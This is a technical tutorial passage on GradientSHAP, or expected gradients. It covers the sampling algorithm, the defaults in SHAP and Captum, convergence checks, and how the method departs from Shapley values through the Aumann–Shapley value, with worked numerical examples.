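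$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{B\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-B_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(B+\alpha(x-B)\bigr)\right].$$

Both formulas give the same quantity, but the second leads to a much better way to estimate it. Suppose we can compute 200 gradients. With the first formula, we might use 4 baselines and 50 points on each line, and the result would depend heavily on which 4 baselines we used. With the second, we can use 200 baselines and one point on each line. One point gives only a rough estimate of the integral for its baseline, but the errors average out over the draws, and 200 baselines represent the background far better than 4.

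Since each baseline's attributions sum to $f(x)-f(B)$, expected gradients sum to the difference between the output and the average output over the background:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\text{EG}_i(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{B\sim D}[f(B)].$$

The background therefore determines both what the attributions add up to and how that total is divided among the inputs. This matters when banks repeat their forecasts of credit losses with new data and assumptions, a case Mei and Lin (2026) discuss in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*. Risk managers want to know how much each change contributed to the difference between two runs. If the background contains only the inputs to the earlier run, GradientSHAP is a random estimate of integrated gradients, and its attributions sum on average to that difference. With a broader background, the attributions explain the difference between the new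 forecast and an average forecast instead of the difference between the two runs.

### The algorithm

GradientSHAP estimates expected gradients by sampling. For an input $x$, each draw has four steps:

1. Draw a baseline $B$ from the background distribution.
2. Draw a number $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and find the point $B+\alpha(x-B)$.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at that point.
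4. Multiply the gradient by $x-B$, feature by feature.

The estimate is the average of these products over all draws. Within a draw, all features share the same baseline and the same $\alpha$, so the point always lies on the straight line between the baseline and the input.

For example, let $f = x_1x_2$ and let the input be (2, 1), so the output is 2. The background consists of (0, 0) and (1, 0) with equal probability, and the output is 0 at both. The gradient of $f$ is $(x_2, x_1)$.

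We first compute the exact answer. On the line from (0, 0), the point is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$ and the gradient is $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$, which averages (1/2, 1). Multiplying by the difference (2, 1) gives attributions of (1, 1). On the line from (1, 0), the point is $(1+\alpha, \alpha)$ and the average gradient is (1/2, 3/2). Multiplying by the difference (1, 1) gives (0.5, 1.5). The expected gradients are the average of the two results, (0.75, 1.25), which sums to 2 as completeness requires. They equal the marginal Shapley values in this example, but for most functions they don't.

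Now suppose we make only two draws:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Point on the line | (0.6, 0.3) | (1.8, 0.8) |
| Gradient | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.8) |
| Input minus baseline | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Product | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.8) |

The average of the two products is (0.7, 1.2). This is close to the exact answer, but it sums to 1.9 instead of 2. Completeness holds for the expected value, so an estimate from a finite number of draws generally satisfies it only approximately.

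In this example, the result of a single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.52 for each feature. Averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of draws, so the error is about 0.23 after 5 draws and 0.04 after 200.

### What each draw costs

GradientSHAP suits models with many features mainly because one backward pass gives the slopes for all $d$ features. The pass works back from the output to the input one layer at a time. At each layer, it computes how the output depends on every unit, then uses these results to do the same for the layer below. GradientSHAP therefore needs one forward and one backward pass per draw, whatever the number of features. Explaining 100 images with 200 draws each takes 20,000 forward and 20,000 backward passes, whether an image has 784 pixels or 50,000, although each pass takes longer on a larger image.

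GradientSHAP makes it feasible to compute attributions for very fine-grained features. In *X-CAL*, Sanchis-Agudo, Cremades and colleagues (2026) studied air flow around a square cylinder with a network that compresses each snapshot of the flow into a few numbers. They used GradientSHAP to find which parts of the flow determine each number. Their slice through the flow has 300 by 100 grid points, and GradientSHAP gives each of the 30,000 points its own attribution.

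The number of draws needed depends on the variance. If the model is linear and there is only one baseline, every draw gives the exact answer, so one is enough. The variance increases when the slopes change a lot along a line or when the baselines differ a lot. Halving the random error takes four times as many draws.

Using 1,000 synthetic cases with 60 features, Erion and colleagues compared attributions from smaller numbers of background samples with those from 1,000, and found little change after 100 to 200. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that far fewer samples were enough for a system that recommends pressure and speed settings. Over 72 pairs of an input and a baseline, GradientSHAP with a few points per line agreed closely with KernelSHAP (a correlation above 0.99 for the single-number features), while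 KernelSHAP took about 100 samples to converge. But that test fixed the baseline in each pair, which removes one of the two sources of variance. A deep image classifier with varied background samples will usually need more draws.

### The SHAP and Captum implementations

Most people use GradientSHAP through one of two packages. It is named GradientExplainer in the SHAP package, which Lundberg started, and GradientShap in Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch. Both versions follow the four steps above, but with different defaults.

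| | GradientExplainer (SHAP) | GradientShap (Captum) |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per input by default | 200 | 5 |
| Noise added to the input by default | None | None |
| Frameworks | TensorFlow and PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Optional error information | Variances | Completeness gap for each draw |

The difference in the number of draws matters most. By default, Captum bases each explanation on at most 5 inputs, even if the user supplies a background of 1,000. In the example above, the typical error after 5 draws is nearly a third of the first feature's attribution. Five draws may be enough for a quick look or for an average over many inputs, but they are too few to explain a single prediction reliably unless the model is close to linear and the baselines are similar.

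Both packages can add Gaussian noise to the input before each draw. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image because the gradients of image classifiers can differ sharply between nearly identical images. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) and Captum's own description both describe the noise as part of GradientSHAP, but Captum sets its standard deviation to zero by default, so no noise is added unless the user changes this setting.

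Adding noise changes the quantity that the method estimates. Each draw explains a slightly different input $x+\varepsilon$, so with many draws the attributions sum to

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]-\mathbb{E}[f(B)]$$

instead of $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(B)]$. For a linear model the two are equal. But for $f(x)=x^2$ at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the total from 1 to 1.25, and more draws will not bring it back to 1. The result may be a smoother picture, but it explains the average output in a neighbourhood of the input.

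Captum can also return a *convergence delta*, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output they should add up to. It reports one delta per draw, comparing the sum of that draw's product with $f(x)-f(B)$ for the draw's own baseline. These deltas can be large even when the final estimate is good, because taking more draws shrinks their signed average but not the individual deltas. In the two-draw example, both outputs change by 2. The first product sums to 1.2, which is 0.8 too low, and the second sums to 2.6, which is 0.6 too high. The signed gaps average −0.1, which is the error in the total of the final estimate.

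A small average gap is necessary for a good estimate but doesn't guarantee one, because errors in different features can cancel. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), with a background that is half (1, 0) and half (0, 1). The exact attributions are 0.5 each. A single draw with the baseline (1, 0) gives attributions of (0, 1), which have the correct sum and a delta of zero, but each is off by 0.5. The delta also compares the attributions only with the baselines that were drawn, so it can be small even when those baselines are an unusual sample of the background.

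The variation between draws is a better guide to the error in each feature's attribution, and SHAP can optionally return these variances. With either package, a user can also repeat the calculation with a different random seed and see how much the attributions change. Mei and Lin recommend fixing the seed for results that others must reproduce, and reporting the standard error as well as the gap in completeness. These checks measure only how well the method has estimated expected gradients, not how far the attributions are from the Shapley values.

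Another Captum option removes the multiplication by $x-B$. The result is an average slope, which describes how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. It doesn't satisfy completeness and has different units, so it shouldn't be compared with ordinary GradientSHAP attributions.

### Text and models without useful gradients

GradientSHAP needs inputs that can change continuously, but text is made of discrete tokens. Each token in a language model has an arbitrary ID number, so if "cat" is token 40 and "dog" is token 60, token 50 does not have a meaning halfway between them.

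The usual solution is for GradientSHAP to draw its lines between *embeddings* instead of tokens. A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and everything after that step is differentiable. The 2017 paper on integrated gradients suggests the zero vector as a baseline for text. In the SHAP package, the user can name a layer of the network and get attributions for the inputs to that layer.

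This gives an attribution for every number in every embedding, which is too many to read. Adding up the attributions within each token's embedding gives one number per token and preserves completeness, which other ways of combining them do not. Interpreto's *Gradient Shap*, an implementation for language models, merges tokens into words and by default averages their attributions, so a word split into three tokens gets a third of their total. Its documentation describes multiplying the gradients by the embeddings themselves, which is the same as multiplying by $x-B$ only if the baseline is zero. The package uses 10 draws by default and adds noise to the baseline, so its baselines are not exactly zero.

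The points between two embeddings don't correspond to actual text, so the gradients there may be unreliable even when the multiplication and the sum are done correctly. Model outputs can be unreliable in the same way for the unrealistic inputs used in marginal Shapley values. The concern also applies to a photograph blended with a random background image.

Models whose output changes in steps present a more serious problem. Mei and Lin point out that credit-risk models often sort quantities such as balances into buckets. Suppose a score is 0 for incomes below 50,000 and 10 for incomes above, and we compare an income of 60,000 with a baseline of 40,000. The score changes by 10, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. Every draw therefore gives an attribution of zero, and so does the average of any number of draws. Completeness fails because the slope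 doesn't account for the jump. The output of a decision tree also changes in steps, so GradientSHAP is of no use for decision trees.

Mei and Lin suggest three ways around this problem: replace the step with a smooth function, fit a differentiable model that imitates the original, or use ordinary Shapley values for the discrete inputs and gradients for the rest. All three require some care. For example, smoothing the step changes the model, so the new model's attributions are informative about the original only if the two behave alike.

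### Origins in training with attribution penalties

Captum, Interpreto and many papers cite Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper for GradientSHAP, but the main text of that paper doesn't contain the method. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, version 0.19.3, released on 7 July 2018, included a fully functional GradientExplainer, and PyTorch support followed in November. The notes don't describe the algorithm, but according to the package's current documentation, GradientExplainer computes expected gradients. Erion and colleagues, including Lundberg, presented expected gradients as a new method in June 2019, so a paper that uses GradientSHAP should cite their paper.

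Erion and colleagues wanted to use attributions during training as well as to explain finished models. They proposed adding a penalty to the training objective when the attributions have an undesirable pattern, such as neighbouring pixels with very different attributions. They called this an *attribution prior*. Earlier work had penalised plain gradients, but because of saturation, a network can have a small gradient for a feature it still relies on.

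Integrated gradients avoid saturation but were too slow to use during training, which needs attributions for every example at every step. Computing each attribution takes tens or hundreds of gradients, and in an earlier experiment that the paper cites, training with integrated gradients took up to 30 times longer than normal. Expected gradients made it possible to use a single draw per example. The resulting attributions are very noisy, but training already works with noisy gradients from small batches of data, and much of the noise averages out over thousands of steps. The baselines came from other examples in the same batch, which avoided reading more data.

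The averaging isn't perfect. The penalty for images, for example, uses the absolute difference between neighbouring attributions, and noise increases this difference on average, even when the true difference is zero. A penalty based on one draw is therefore higher on average than a penalty on the exact expected gradients. The main evidence that one draw is enough is that it worked in the image experiments. The other two experiments, on drug response and mortality, used 10 and 100 background samples respectively.

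This kind of training had mixed results on images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the penalty made attributions smoother and more than doubled accuracy on very noisy test images, but accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty that lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point gave a modest gain, as did a penalty on plain gradients. On handwritten digits, penalising gradients worked about as well as penalising expected gradients.

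The drug-response experiment gave clearer evidence. Its model used gene activity to predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, and was trained with a penalty that encouraged related genes to have similar attributions. This improved predictions on new patients, while the same penalty on plain gradients didn't improve them significantly. The penalty also didn't help when the relationships between genes were randomly shuffled, so the improvement seems to come from the biological information. The mortality experiment trained models on only 100 patients at a time and penalised attributions spread over many features. Over 200 repetitions, this penalty gave more accurate predictions than the others tested.

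Erion and colleagues also tested expected gradients as an explanation method, using 18 measures from the SHAP package's benchmarks. For each measure, they ranked the features by attribution, hid them one after another, and recorded how the model's output or accuracy changed. The measures differ in which features they hide or keep, whether they use positive, negative or absolute attributions, and how they fill in the hidden values. The researchers used synthetic data with 60 features, including some groups of three that were almost perfectly correlated, and a target that was a linear function of the features.

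Expected gradients scored higher than integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 measures and marginally lower on the other (0.919 against 0.920). The margin was small, with typical scores of 3.73 and 3.67. Both methods did far better than plain gradients on most measures. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.00007 for the advantage of expected gradients over integrated gradients, calculated as if the measures were 18 independent trials. But they all used the same data and similar procedures, so a method that does well on one is likely to do well on others, and the evidence is weaker than such a small *p*-value would normally indicate. On a second synthetic dataset without the correlated groups, expected gradients came first or tied for first on all 18 measures.

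These benchmark scores depend on how the attributions rank the features, so doubling every attribution would leave the scores unchanged. They are evidence that expected gradients could identify the features that mattered to models of a simple linear target. However, the benchmarks did not compare the attributions with Shapley values, and a method can rank features well but still give them the wrong amounts of credit.

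## What GradientSHAP estimates instead of the Shapley value

With enough draws, GradientSHAP converges to expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over the background. Marginal Shapley values average baseline Shapley values over the same background. Expected gradients and marginal Shapley values divide the same total, $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(B)]$, but they can divide it differently because integrated gradients follow the *Aumann–Shapley value*, the counterpart of the Shapley value for inputs that can be supplied in any amount.

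### The Aumann–Shapley value

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed this value in their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, which studies games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. Economists use it to share costs. Suppose two departments use $q_1$ and $q_2$ hours of a shared computing service, and supplying those hours costs $C(q_1,q_2)$. A department's use is a quantity, so it isn't simply present or absent. The Aumann–Shapley rule lets both quantities grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels, and charges department $i$ its average marginal cost along the way, multiplied by its hours:

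$$q_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(tq_1,\,tq_2)\,dt .$$

If we replace the cost with the model's output and the hours with the feature values, this becomes the formula for integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that baseline Shapley values correspond to a competing cost-sharing rule called Shapley–Shubik.

### Two functions on the same diagonal

The two rules are easier to compare if we describe both with the same coordinates. Fix an input $x$ and a baseline $b$, and let $p_i$ be how far feature $i$ has moved from its baseline value ($p_i=0$) to its input value ($p_i=1$). The model's output is then a function of these positions:

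$$F(p_1,\dots,p_d)=f\bigl(b_1+p_1(x_1-b_1),\,\dots,\,b_d+p_d(x_d-b_d)\bigr).$$

The possible positions form a cube with $2^d$ corners. At each corner, every feature has either its full input value or its full baseline value, so the corners are the hybrid inputs that define the baseline value function $v_b$. The straight line from the baseline to the input is the cube's diagonal, where all the positions are equal. By the chain rule, the slope of $F$ in $p_i$ is $x_i-b_i$ times the slope of $f$ in $x_i$, so

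$$\text{IG}_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

The Shapley value depends only on the corners. However, the game theorist Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that it is also an integral along the diagonal, but of a different function. This function is the *multilinear extension* of the value function:

$$\tilde v(p_1,\dots,p_d)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Bigl(\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-p_i)\Bigr)v(S).$$

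$\tilde v$ is the expected value of $v$ when each feature $i$ is present independently with probability $p_i$. A position of 0.3 in $F$ means that a feature has moved 30% of the way to its input value, whereas in $\tilde v$ it means that the feature has a 30% chance of being fully present.

To see the connection with the Shapley value, let each feature arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders of arrival are then equally likely. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, every other feature has already arrived with probability $t$. The expected marginal contribution of $i$ at that moment is therefore the expected value of $v$ with $i$ present minus the expected value with $i$ absent. Because $\tilde v$ is linear in $p_i$, this difference equals its slope in $p_i$. Averaging over the time of arrival gives

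$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\tilde v}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

For example, take $f=x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Between the baseline and the input, the model is $F=p_1^2p_2$. The only hybrid input with a nonzero output has both features present, so $\tilde v=p_1p_2$. On the diagonal, the slopes of $F$ are $2t^2$ and $t^2$, which integrate to the integrated gradients, 2/3 and 1/3. The slopes of $\tilde v$ are both $t$, which integrates to 1/2, so both Shapley values are 1/2.

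### When the two values agree

A model is *multilinear* if its output changes linearly with each feature while the others are held fixed. Linear models are multilinear, and so are products of different features, such as $x_1x_2x_3$. For these models, $F$ and $\tilde v$ are both linear in each position. A function that is linear in each position is determined by its values at the corners, where $F$ and $\tilde v$ agree, so they are the same function and have the same integrals. This holds for every baseline, so expected gradients equal the marginal Shapley values for any background, which is why the two agreed exactly for $f=x_1x_2$ in the worked example of GradientSHAP.

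The two methods also agree when the model is curved in a feature, provided the curved part involves no other feature. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) considers additive models, in which the output is a sum of functions $h_i$ of one feature each. With the same background, both methods give feature $i$ the value $h_i(x_i)$ minus the average of $h_i$ over that background. Both methods are also linear in the model, so they agree for any sum of single-feature functions and multilinear terms.

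This covers every quadratic function, because each term contains either one feature or a product of two. The gradient of a quadratic function changes linearly along the path, so its average equals the gradient halfway between the baseline and the input. That single gradient therefore gives all $d$ baseline Shapley values exactly. Among polynomials, the simplest disagreements come from cubic terms such as $x_1^2x_2$, where the output is nonlinear in a feature that also interacts with another.

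Even when integrated gradients and Shapley values differ for individual baselines, the differences can cancel in the average over the background. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1), suppose half the background is (0, 0) and half is (0, 2). Integrated gradients give the first feature 1/6 more than its Shapley value against (0, 0) (2/3 instead of 1/2) and 1/6 less against (0, 2) (4/3 instead of 3/2). Expected gradients and marginal Shapley values are therefore both (1, 0). This cancellation depends on the background, so it isn't safe to assume it for a new model.

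### Independence and linearity

Captum's documentation says that GradientShap assumes independent features and a linear explanation model. These two conditions have different purposes.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values are equal when the features are independent. Comparing GradientSHAP with the marginal values doesn't require independence, because GradientSHAP draws its baselines without regard to the input's values. For a linear model with correlated features, GradientSHAP converges to the marginal values, which generally differ from the conditional ones.

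Expected gradients can differ from the Shapley value even when the features are independent. Suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is again $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1). Both features differ from the baseline only when it is (0, 0), which has probability 1/4. The marginal and conditional Shapley values are both (3/8, 3/8), but the expected gradients are (5/12, 1/3).

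The second condition is ambiguous. In Lundberg and Lee's framework, the explanation model is the function $g(z')$ that adds up the attributions. This function is linear for any original model, so taken literally the condition excludes nothing. If the condition means that the original model $f$ is linear, it guarantees agreement with marginal Shapley values but is stricter than necessary, since multilinear and additive models also guarantee this agreement. To guarantee agreement with conditional Shapley values, we need feature independence as well as one of these conditions on the model.

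### Disagreements that more draws do not remove

These examples all use a baseline of zero. The two rules agree on the first because it is multilinear, and they disagree in different ways on the others.

| Model | Input | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| $\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2-2)$ | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |
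| $\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | (5, 4, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ | (5, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) |
| $(x_1+x_2)^3$ | (5, 1) | (170, 46) | (180, 36) |

The third model is a single ReLU unit. Neither feature can activate it alone, so each gets half the credit under the Shapley value. On the gradient path, the unit becomes active two thirds of the way along. From there to the input, its slopes are 2 and 1, so the features get credit in a 2:1 ratio. The two attributions can therefore disagree even for one ordinary unit.

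The usual checks can be misleading, as the maximum function shows. The first feature is the largest at every point on the path, so the gradient is (1, 0, 0) and every draw gives (5, 0, 0). The variance between draws is zero and each draw satisfies completeness exactly, but the second feature's attribution is 0 instead of its Shapley value of 2.

Computing the path integral exactly doesn't generally give the Shapley value either. In *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a graph neural network whose output is a polynomial in its inputs. With $L$ polynomial blocks, the polynomial has degree at most $2^L$, and a weighted average of $2^{L-1}$ gradients gives the path integral, which is the Aumann–Shapley value, exactly apart from rounding. This value equals the baseline Shapley value when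 there is one block, because the output is then at most quadratic, but the two can differ when there are more blocks.

### Models with many features

Whether the gap shrinks as $d$ grows depends on how the model combines its features.

Suppose $f=u^2w$, where $u$ is the mean of a first group of $n$ features and $w$ is the mean of a second group of $n$ features. Every feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients give the first group a total of 2/3 for every $n$, because $u$ and $w$ both equal $t$ at a fraction $t$ of the way along the path.

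For the Shapley value, let each feature in the first group be present with probability $p$, and each feature in the second with probability $q$. The mean $u$ is then the fraction of the first group that is present. The average of $u^2$ is $p^2+p(1-p)/n$, its squared mean plus its variance. On these probabilities, the multilinear extension is

$$\tilde v(p,q)=\Bigl(p^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Bigr)q .$$

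The slope in $p$ is the sum of the slopes for all the features in the first group. Integrating it along the diagonal therefore gives the group's total Shapley value:

$$\int_0^1\Bigl(2t^2+\frac{t-2t^2}{n}\Bigr)dt=\frac23-\frac1{6n}.$$

The total is 0.5 for one feature per group, 0.65 for ten and 0.665 for a hundred. With many features, the fraction of them present is almost always close to $t$. A random hybrid input then has nearly the same $u$ and $w$ as the corresponding point on the path, and the model's output depends only on these means.

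When a model outputs the maximum of its features, integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree more as the number of features grows. Suppose one of $d$ features is 1.01 and the others are all 1. Whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to at least 1, so averaging over all orders gives each feature $1/d$. The largest feature also raises the output by another 0.01 wherever it comes in the order, so its Shapley value is $1/d+0.01$. With 100 features, that is 0.02, while integrated gradients give it the full 1.01.

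A smooth model can also have a gap that doesn't shrink. Suppose an all-white image (every pixel is 1) has two regions, and we explain it against a black baseline. Let $w$ be the mean brightness of the second region and $r$ the roughness of the first, measured as the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels. The model is $f=w(1-r)$. Along the gradient path, the whole image brightens evenly, so the first region always has zero roughness and a zero gradient, and the second region gets all the credit.

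The hybrid inputs mix black and white pixels. When each pixel is present with probability $t$, neighbouring pixels differ with probability $2t(1-t)$, so the first region is rough until nearly all its pixels are present. Adding the last pixels smooths the region again, and the output rises. The Shapley totals are 1/3 for the first region and 2/3 for the second, regardless of the number of pixels. Image classifiers also respond to edges and textures, so having many pixels is not by itself a reason to expect agreement.

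### Splitting features into smaller players

Splitting each feature into smaller players makes the Shapley value approach the Aumann–Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treat every step as a player. If three of a feature's ten steps are present, the feature is 30% of the way from the baseline to the input. Adding the steps in a random order traces a zigzag path through the cube, and these paths stay closer to the diagonal as $m$ grows. For a smooth model, the total Shapley value of a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradient.

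For $x_1^2x_2$, the calculation is the same as with two groups, so the first feature gets $2/3-1/(6m)$. The split game differs from the original because it evaluates the model at intermediate values, which the ordinary Shapley value never uses.

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) proves a version of this result for changes between two inputs, such as a rejected loan application and an altered one that the model accepts. The method first breaks the change in output into contributions from single features and interactions between groups of features. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved. Aumann-SHAP instead splits every feature in the interaction into steps, computes the steps' Shapley values and adds them up for each feature.

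The shares converge to the integral along the diagonal if the interaction is continuously differentiable throughout the cube and the number of steps grows for every feature involved. Tree ensembles don't meet the first condition because their outputs jump. The method still gives an answer for them at any finite number of steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that these answers converge.

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja et al., 2026) applies the theory of infinitely many players to *neural operators*. These networks take a whole function as input, such as the temperature along a rod, and predict another function, such as the temperature some time later. The same network can accept 128 measurements along the rod or 1,024. The players are regions of space, and a finer grid divides them into smaller regions.

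Their theorem requires the network to be continuously differentiable as a map between functions, and it assumes a fixed set of smooth masks, which determine how the input can switch from the baseline to its actual values. Dividing the regions further then lets each mask be partly present, just as splitting a feature into steps does. Under these conditions, the Shapley values converge to the Aumann–Shapley value as the divisions become finer.

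In their experiments, Stiller and colleagues used a new set of masks for each grid because this worked best, but they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case. If each new pixel can only be fully present or fully absent, a finer grid adds more black-and-white patterns instead of making the hybrid inputs more like an evenly dimmed image. As the roughness example shows, the Shapley values then need not converge to integrated gradients.

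### Measurements on trained networks

Stiller and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with Shapley values on trained neural operators. They computed integrated gradients with 50 steps along the path from a single baseline, so the comparison doesn't include the noise from GradientSHAP's random draws. They estimated the reference Shapley values by sampling, using 300,000 model evaluations. The table gives median results for the prediction at one point in space. Attributions of zero everywhere would have an error of 1.

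| Simulation | Players | Correlation with reference | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation (one-dimensional flow) | 64 | 0.999 | 0.043 |
| | 256 | 0.997 | 0.094 |
| | 1,024 | 0.958 | 0.317 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| | 256 | 0.915 | 0.455 |
| | 1,024 | 0.898 | 0.529 |
| Flow past a cylinder | 64 | 0.916 | 0.415 |

With 64 players, integrated gradients are nearly interchangeable with Shapley values for the Burgers equation, but for shallow water their typical error is almost three quarters of the size of the attributions.

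A separate test that doesn't use the reference supports the second result. It measures how well the attributions predict the model's output on random coalitions, with 1 as a perfect score. In the shallow-water case, integrated gradients scored 0.42 and KernelSHAP 0.55.

The table doesn't show a simple effect of the number of players. Shapley values are harder to estimate with 1,024 players, so some of the larger error for the Burgers equation may come from errors in the reference estimates. Integrated gradients still scored 0.985 on the coalition test for that equation. Some grids were also coarser or finer than those used to train the networks, so the networks' behaviour may have changed along with the number of players.

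Stiller and colleagues say the two values agree well on most of their equations because the games are close to additive. Additivity makes the two values agree for any number of features, so these results aren't evidence that having many features closes the gap. When the researchers replaced the prediction with a yes-or-no decision, the gradient was zero, so integrated gradients gave no credit to any region.

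The process-control test described in the previous section is another favourable case. Neither study tested image classifiers or language models, so their results don't establish how large the gap is for those models.

Some indirect evidence comes from Belahcen and Mussard, who compared ordinary Shapley values with their stepwise version for a ResNet-18 image classifier, using 109 pixels that differed between a handwritten 1 and a 7. With ten steps per pixel, the 25 highest-ranked pixels were largely the same under both methods. Changing pixels in order of attribution made the classifier favour the 7 after four changes with the stepwise ranking and after five with the ordinary one. This difference of one pixel means little because the test used a single pair of images and both rankings came from random sampling.

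On a credit dataset with a tree ensemble, the two methods ranked the changed features differently in 17 of 138 cases. Only 2.5 features changed per case on average, so this is weak evidence about models with many features. Both experiments also used a finite number of steps instead of integrated gradients.

### Bias or a different rule

If the goal is to compute marginal Shapley values, the gap is a bias. Readers will naturally assume that goal when someone reports GradientSHAP results as SHAP values, and the SHAP package encourages this by returning them from a function called `shap_values`. If the goal is to compute expected gradients, GradientSHAP has no such bias, because the Shapley value is not the quantity being estimated.

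Belahcen and Mussard argue the opposite, that the Shapley value is the biased one. In their simulation with the model $x_1x_2^2+x_3$, the Shapley value divides the interaction equally between the first two features, while their stepwise method approaches 1/3 and 2/3. But they define the correct answer as the integral along the diagonal, so the simulation confirms that their method converges to the Aumann–Shapley value and can't show that this is the right way to divide the credit.

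The same problem affects Belahcen and Mussard's medical example, a tree ensemble that predicts heart disease. An interaction between cholesterol and two exercise measurements adds 0.0103 to its output. An equal split gives cholesterol +0.0034, while the stepwise method gives it −0.0044. They call the positive sign an error that could mislead doctors, but both divisions add up to the same total, and the data don't determine which sign is correct.

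The choice between baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients is better understood by comparing their properties. Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness result for baseline Shapley values has a counterpart for integrated gradients. Apart from some technical conditions, each result has one axiom that the other lacks, and the rest are the same.

The extra property for baseline Shapley values is *demand monotonicity*, which means that if the output never falls when a feature increases, increasing that feature must not reduce its attribution. Integrated gradients can violate this. Suppose a factory has two stages with capacities $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output is the smaller of the two. With $x_2=5$, raising $x_1$ from 4 to 6 increases the output from 4 to 5. The first stage is no longer the bottleneck, so its integrated gradients attribution falls from 4 to 0, while its Shapley value rises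 from 2 to 2.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi also use a minimum to compare the rules, but they give Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for $\min(5,1)$, which result from removing an absent feature from the minimum. Their own definition instead sets an absent feature to its baseline of 0, which makes both values 1/2.

For integrated gradients, the extra property is *proportionality*, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. In the example $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), a unit of either feature has the same effect on the output. Integrated gradients give both features 36 per unit. The Shapley value gives the first feature 34 per unit and the second 46, so the attribution per unit depends on how the total of 6 is split between the features.

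The kind of feature also affects which rule makes more sense. In the example with two group means, the first group's Shapley total depends on the number of features it contains, while its integrated gradients always add up to 2/3. For a photograph, this favours integrated gradients, since the number of pixels depends on the camera. Sundararajan and Najmi add that the path from a black baseline passes through dimmed versions of the picture, which are more realistic than mixtures of its pixels with black ones. But if a feature records whether someone has ever defaulted on a loan, a value of 0.4 has no meaning, and the Shapley value has the advantage because it uses only 0 and 1.

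## Estimating Shapley values from random orderings

A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all $d!$ orders in which the features can be added. *Permutation sampling* estimates this value by averaging over a random sample of orders, with a random error that shrinks as the sample grows. GradientSHAP is fast because it estimates a different quantity. Permutation sampling uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so it also works for decision trees and other models whose output changes in steps.

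### How permutation sampling works

Mann and Shapley first used this estimator in 1960, and Castro, Gómez and Tejada studied it in more detail in 2009, according to Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*. To estimate baseline Shapley values, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Shuffle the features into a random order.
2. Evaluate the model on the baseline.
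3. Switch the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, in the shuffled order, and evaluate the model after each switch.
4. Credit each feature with the change in output when it was switched.

A feature's estimate is its average credit over all the sampled orders.

For example, let $f = 4x_1x_2 + 2x_2x_3 + x_3$, with the input (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). The output is 7 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Suppose the two sampled orders are 2, 1, 3 and 3, 2, 1. In the first, switching $x_2$ leaves the output at 0, switching $x_1$ raises it to 4, and switching $x_3$ raises it to 7. In the second, the output rises from 0 to 1, then 3, then 7.

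| Feature | Order 2, 1, 3 | Order 3, 2, 1 | Estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $x_3$ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

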